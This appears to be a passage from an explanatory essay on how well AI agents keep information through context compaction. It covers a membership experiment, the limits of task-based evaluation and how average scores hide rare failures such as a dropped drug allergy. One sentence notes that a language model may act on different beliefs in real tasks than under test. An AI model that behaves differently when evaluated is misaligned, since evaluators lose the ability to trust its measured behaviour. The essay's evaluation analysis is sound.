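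Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that the result would be used only to check whether an item was on the list. Its answers afterwards were barely better than guessing and much worse than those of a Bloom filter of the same size. A control experiment traced the errors to the compaction. The results show how far the service falls short of the theoretical limit, but a language model may not be able to reach that limit, because it would have to decode something like a Bloom filter in its context. The theory also covers only one round of compaction, whereas in a long session each summary builds on the last and lost information can't be recovered.

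### How broad the tasks must be

Good performance proves only that an agent remembers what its tasks required. If the sign in the corridor is also red or blue, and the colour never affects the reward, an agent that opens the right door every time may have forgotten the colour. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem can guarantee that an agent keeps distinctions the tasks never test. The evaluation must also include enough bets where "yes" is clearly right and enough where "no" is. Otherwise, an agent could do well by always giving the same answer.

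The number of goals matters less than their content. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only $n$ carefully chosen goals for each transition. Cifuentes shows that, for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as having the gate open $r$ times in a row or stay shut $s$ times in a row. But the agent must accept any goal the tester sets. A network trained to walk down one corridor has no input for receiving such goals. A language model can accept any of them, but it may act on different beliefs in a real task than in the test.

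Averages can also hide rare failures. An agent with an average regret of 1% may still merge histories on up to 2% of the pairs and bets where the right answer is practically certain. A medical assistant could drop a patient's drug allergy from its notes and still stay within that limit if few of the test questions concerned allergies. To certify that it remembers allergies, a tester would have to give it pairs of records that differ only in the allergy, have it compact its notes as usual, and report its prescriptions for those pairs separately from its average score.
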